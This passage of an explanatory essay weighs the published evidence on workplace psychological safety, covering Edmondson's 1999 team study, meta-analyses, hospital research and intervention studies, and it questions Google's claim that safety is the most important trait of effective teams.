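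Majors is reporting what she has seen and has no survey showing how common this view is. Edmondson evidently thinks misunderstandings are common enough to need correcting. In 2025 she and the management researcher Michaela Kerrissey published an article on them in the Harvard Business Review, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* summarises. Edmondson had already defined psychological safety more plainly as "a sense of felt permission for candor" in her interview with Lean Blog.

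Edmondson's and Duhigg's own writing partly explains why readers confused psychological safety with emotional support. Edmondson's 1999 paper describes a climate in which people are "comfortable being themselves". Duhigg quotes that phrase and tells the story of Sakaguchi's illness. He also draws his own lesson from Project Aristotle, that nobody wants to put on a "work face" at the office and that people must sometimes be free to share what scares them in order to feel psychologically safe.

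The survey items Google has published measure something narrower, namely whether people feel safe expressing divergent opinions and whether teammates hold mistakes against them. A person can feel safe disagreeing and still find the disagreement unpleasant. Google's result therefore doesn't support managers who hold back criticism to keep everyone comfortable, and team members who do the same may be showing the silence that psychological safety is supposed to prevent.

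## What published research has found on the same question

Google's data remain private, but researchers have published hundreds of studies of psychological safety. These studies bear on three claims that people often treat as one: that safer teams perform better, that safety matters more than any other team trait, and that making a team safer improves its performance. Evidence for one claim needn't support the others. For example, if safer teams perform better only because success makes people feel safe, a manager who raises safety won't improve performance.

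### Edmondson's 51 teams

Edmondson's 1999 study, which introduced her survey, also tested whether safer teams did better. Her 51 teams at the furniture manufacturer included sales and product development teams, whose work was broadly similar to that of the teams Google studied. She measured performance by asking two or three managers outside each team who received its work to rate statements such as "This team does superb work."

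Psychological safety correlated at 0.47 with these managers' ratings and at 0.72 with members' ratings of their own team. The gap suggests how much a correlation can be inflated when the same people rate both safety and the team. The lower figure is more trustworthy, but with only 51 teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.66.

Edmondson proposed that safety improves performance indirectly, because people who feel safe do more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying things out, which in turn improves the team's work. In one of her examples, a production team stained furniture parts. When workers further down the line complained of drips, the stainers used to look for faults in those workers' own work, but in later years they thanked them and fixed the drips. By contrast, some members of a product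 development team were afraid of "getting their hands slapped" by management. That team would work out one design in detail before seeking feedback, then have to abandon it.

Edmondson's statistics are consistent with safety working through learning behaviour. Learning behaviour predicted the outside managers' ratings, and safety predicted learning behaviour. When she put both into the same equation, the coefficient for safety fell from 0.67 to 0.25 and was no longer significant, while learning behaviour remained significant at 0.60. However, the team members had reported both their safety and their learning behaviour, and the two correlated at 0.80, so their effects are hard to separate with only 51 teams. Edmondson also acknowledged that a survey taken at one time can't establish causes. She thought the influence probably runs both ways, since each risk that goes unpunished makes the next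 one feel safer.

### The average across many studies

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. About a third of the studies were dissertations or other unpublished work, which helps because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. These are some of the average correlations with safety:

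| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Satisfaction | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Psychological safety is more closely linked to learning than to performance, as Edmondson's account predicts. But it is also closely linked to satisfaction, and if contented people generally tend to give favourable answers, that would produce much the same pattern.

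The correlations in the table are higher than the ones researchers observed, because Frazier and colleagues corrected them for measurement error. Unreliable measures weaken a correlation, and the standard correction is to divide it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The average observed correlation between a group's safety and its performance was 0.24. If both measures had a reliability of 0.82, for example, the corrected correlation would be 0.24 / √(0.82 × 0.82), or 0.29.

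The link is real but modest. If half of all teams are effective and half count as safe, a correlation of 0.29 means that about 59% of the safer teams would be effective, compared with 41% of the others. Google reported that executives rated safer teams effective twice as often, which would require a correlation of 0.50 under the same assumptions. A lower correlation would be enough if Google compared only the safest and least safe teams, or if executives rated few teams effective.

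Google's basic finding is also unsurprising given the published average correlation of 0.24. If that were the true correlation at Google, a study of 180 teams would find a statistically significant link about nine times in ten. So the finding can be explained without assuming that psychological safety matters more at Google than elsewhere, or that the result was due to chance.

The quality of the underlying evidence is a bigger worry. The measure of safety and the other measure came from different sources in only 13% of the correlations, and researchers took them at different times in only 35%. Correlations were 27% higher when both measures came from the same people at the same time than when the source and the time both differed. Frazier and colleagues call this a major concern, but they found that the links remained moderate and significant under the stricter conditions.

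For individuals, the correlation between psychological safety and performance depended heavily on how performance was measured. It was 0.40 for subjective measures, such as a supervisor's rating, and only 0.07 for objective ones, such as a course result. It was also much higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19). Neither difference was significant for groups, which is mildly reassuring because Google's claim is about teams. But the group estimates were less precise, so real differences would have been harder to detect.

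Researchers have also measured psychological safety less carefully than its popularity would suggest. Liu (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, covered 217 studies and found that people answered the items within each scale consistently enough. But Liu found very little evidence on whether people's scores stay stable when they retake the survey, or whether the scores predict what they should. More than half the samples had used Edmondson's scale, which Liu rated the least rigorous of five.

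Reviews can make the link with performance look stronger than it is. Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological safety*, reviewed 89 studies for the CIPD, a human resources professional body. They list team performance among the outcomes "strongly associated" with safety, by which they mean a correlation above 0.5. But the six correlations in their table range from 0.23 to 0.71, and only two are above 0.5. They quote the meta-analysis's correlation of 0.43 for individuals but not its 0.29 for groups. They do say that most of the studies were surveys taken at a single time, and they gave only eight of the 89 one of their higher grades for trustworthiness.

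### Does safety matter most?

Edmondson's study gives little support to the idea that safety is the most important thing about a team. She tested several predictors of the outside managers' ratings one at a time:

| Predictor | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 26% |
| Coaching by the team leader | 23% |
| Support from the organisation (information, training, rewards) | 22% |
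| Psychological safety | 21% |
| The team's confidence in its own ability | 17% |

With 51 teams, these differences are far too small to rank the predictors. Safety didn't stand out in the table, though one might expect it to if it were "far and away" the most important factor.

The meta-analysis seems to show something different. Frazier and colleagues compared psychological safety with 13 other predictors of individual performance, including personality traits, trust in the leader, clear roles and engagement with one's work. For each one, they measured how much adding safety improved a prediction based on that predictor, and how much adding that predictor improved a prediction based on safety. Safety added more every time. For example, adding safety to role clarity explained another 27 percentage points of the variation, while adding role clarity to safety explained only 5 more. The gap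 was smallest for engagement, where safety added 13 points and engagement added 10.

This is the best published evidence cited here for Google's ranking, but it is fragile. The researchers took the other factors' correlations with performance from earlier meta-analyses of different studies, which may have measured performance differently. Safety's own correlation is also raised considerably by four samples from countries where people tend to find uncertainty threatening, such as Germany, Japan and Israel. In those samples, the corrected correlation between safety and performance was 0.78. In 13 samples from countries more at ease with uncertainty, such as the United States and Australia, it was 0.29, or 0.22 before correction. Engagement (0.36) and a good relationship with one's manager (0.30) both had higher uncorrected correlations than that. So in a country like the United States, both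 might well predict performance better than safety does.

The 13 didn't include ability, the rival predictor that matters most for Google's claim that "who" is less important than "how". Edmondson asked team members whether their colleagues had the skills and training the work required, and another researcher, who hadn't seen the survey results, interviewed managers about the same thing. But she collected the survey answers mainly to give the teams feedback, and left team composition out of her model. The answers might not have settled the question anyway, because the survey items on composition didn't form a distinct group in her statistical checks. People seem to have judged their colleagues' skills partly by how they felt about the team in general.

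In the meta-analysis, safety and role clarity correlated at 0.51 at the group level, so two of Google's five dynamics probably overlap a good deal. Frazier and colleagues treat clear roles as a cause of safety, whereas Rozovsky claimed that safety underpins the other four dynamics, including clear roles. The correlation fits both accounts equally well.

### Hospitals

Hospitals are a useful place to study the question because they routinely record infections and errors. The review that a commenter cited against Google in the 2023 forum exchange appears to be *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*, by Grailey, Murray and colleagues (2021). It covers 62 papers, nine of which found a significant relationship between psychological safety and team outcomes. The review included any study of psychological safety among health workers, whether or not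 it measured an outcome. Twenty-five of the papers were qualitative, most of them based on interviews, and so had no correlation to test. The count of nine is therefore almost no guide to how often researchers looked for a link and failed to find one.

In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) looked for quantitative studies with objective outcomes and found nine, with nearly 18,000 participants, most of them American nurses. Five of the studies reported a significant relationship, but the reviewers said they could draw no clear conclusion.

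Several studies counted reported errors, which depend on what staff are willing to admit as well as on what went wrong. In an earlier hospital study by Edmondson, a nurse told her that people who made mistakes got "put on trial". A ward like that may report few errors even if it makes many. Two of the nine studies found fewer reported errors where safety was higher, and this evidence is stronger than it looks because fear of reporting should have lowered the counts where safety was lower. In a radiation oncology department, however, physicians felt safer than the other professions but used the reporting system less.

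Other outcomes were just as hard to interpret. Psychiatric units with less psychological safety physically restrained patients more often, but units with more of it secluded patients more often, and seclusion is also a last resort. Infection rates are a better measure because they depend less on staff candour. A study of hospital nurses found no significant link between a unit's psychological safety and its rates of catheter-related bloodstream or urinary infections. Infections also depend on how ill the patients are, so a modest benefit from psychological safety would be easy to miss. Still, the hospital evidence is clearly weaker than the average correlation in workplace surveys would suggest.

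### Can a team be too safe?

Psychological safety may help some teams less than others. Edmondson pointed out in 1999 that learning behaviour takes time and that a team on a machine-paced assembly line has little to gain from it. Montgomery and colleagues describe a later study by Eldor and colleagues, which found that a very high level of safety could even worsen nurses' performance of their core duties when their tasks were routine. The nurses may have been distracted or experimented with procedures that were better left alone.

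Frazier and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Pearsall and Ellis, in which teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results were more likely to cheat if they also felt psychologically safe. People who can propose an unpopular idea without embarrassment probably also find it easier to propose a dishonest one.

Neither result is strong evidence against Google's finding, because designing software involves a lot of uncertainty and few people would call it routine. But both are evidence against assuming that a higher score is better for every team. Even within Google, a team that runs the same checks every day may need less experimentation than one building a new product.

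### What happens when someone raises safety

The evidence is thinnest on whether making a team psychologically safer improves its performance, which is what managers mostly want to know. Capezio and colleagues last searched the literature in July 2023 and found no studies that had measured the effect of programmes designed to raise psychological safety. They cite an earlier review of healthcare programmes that tried to raise it through workshops, simulations and videos. Some of these programmes seemed to help and others didn't, and few of the studies had objective measures.

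Psychological safety seems to respond to what leaders do. Capezio and colleagues list an experiment by Ashauer and Macan in which leaders assigned teams "mastery" goals, which focus people on learning a task rather than on how others will judge them. The goals had a large effect on safety, 0.78 standard deviations. But even if those teams had also performed better, safety might not have been the reason, because goals can improve results by directing people's work, whether or not anyone feels safer.

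Ridley and colleagues, whose work Montgomery and colleagues summarise, surveyed about 70 operating room staff at the start of a teamwork training programme, after six months and after a year. Error rates tended to fall, but psychological safety scores didn't change significantly. If the researchers had measured only errors, they might have credited psychological safety for the improvement. The study doesn't show that raising psychological safety is useless, because the training didn't clearly raise it.

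Any gain may also be hard to keep. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which people's psychological safety scores correlated at only 0.27 with their own scores six weeks later. If safety varies that much, an annual survey like Google's is only a rough guide to a team's safety during the rest of the year, and a higher score after a workshop may not last until the next survey. In *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, Edmondson, Kerrissey and Bransby examine when and why safety fluctuates, and suggest that organisations might gain a good deal by continuing to reinforce it, especially for new employees.
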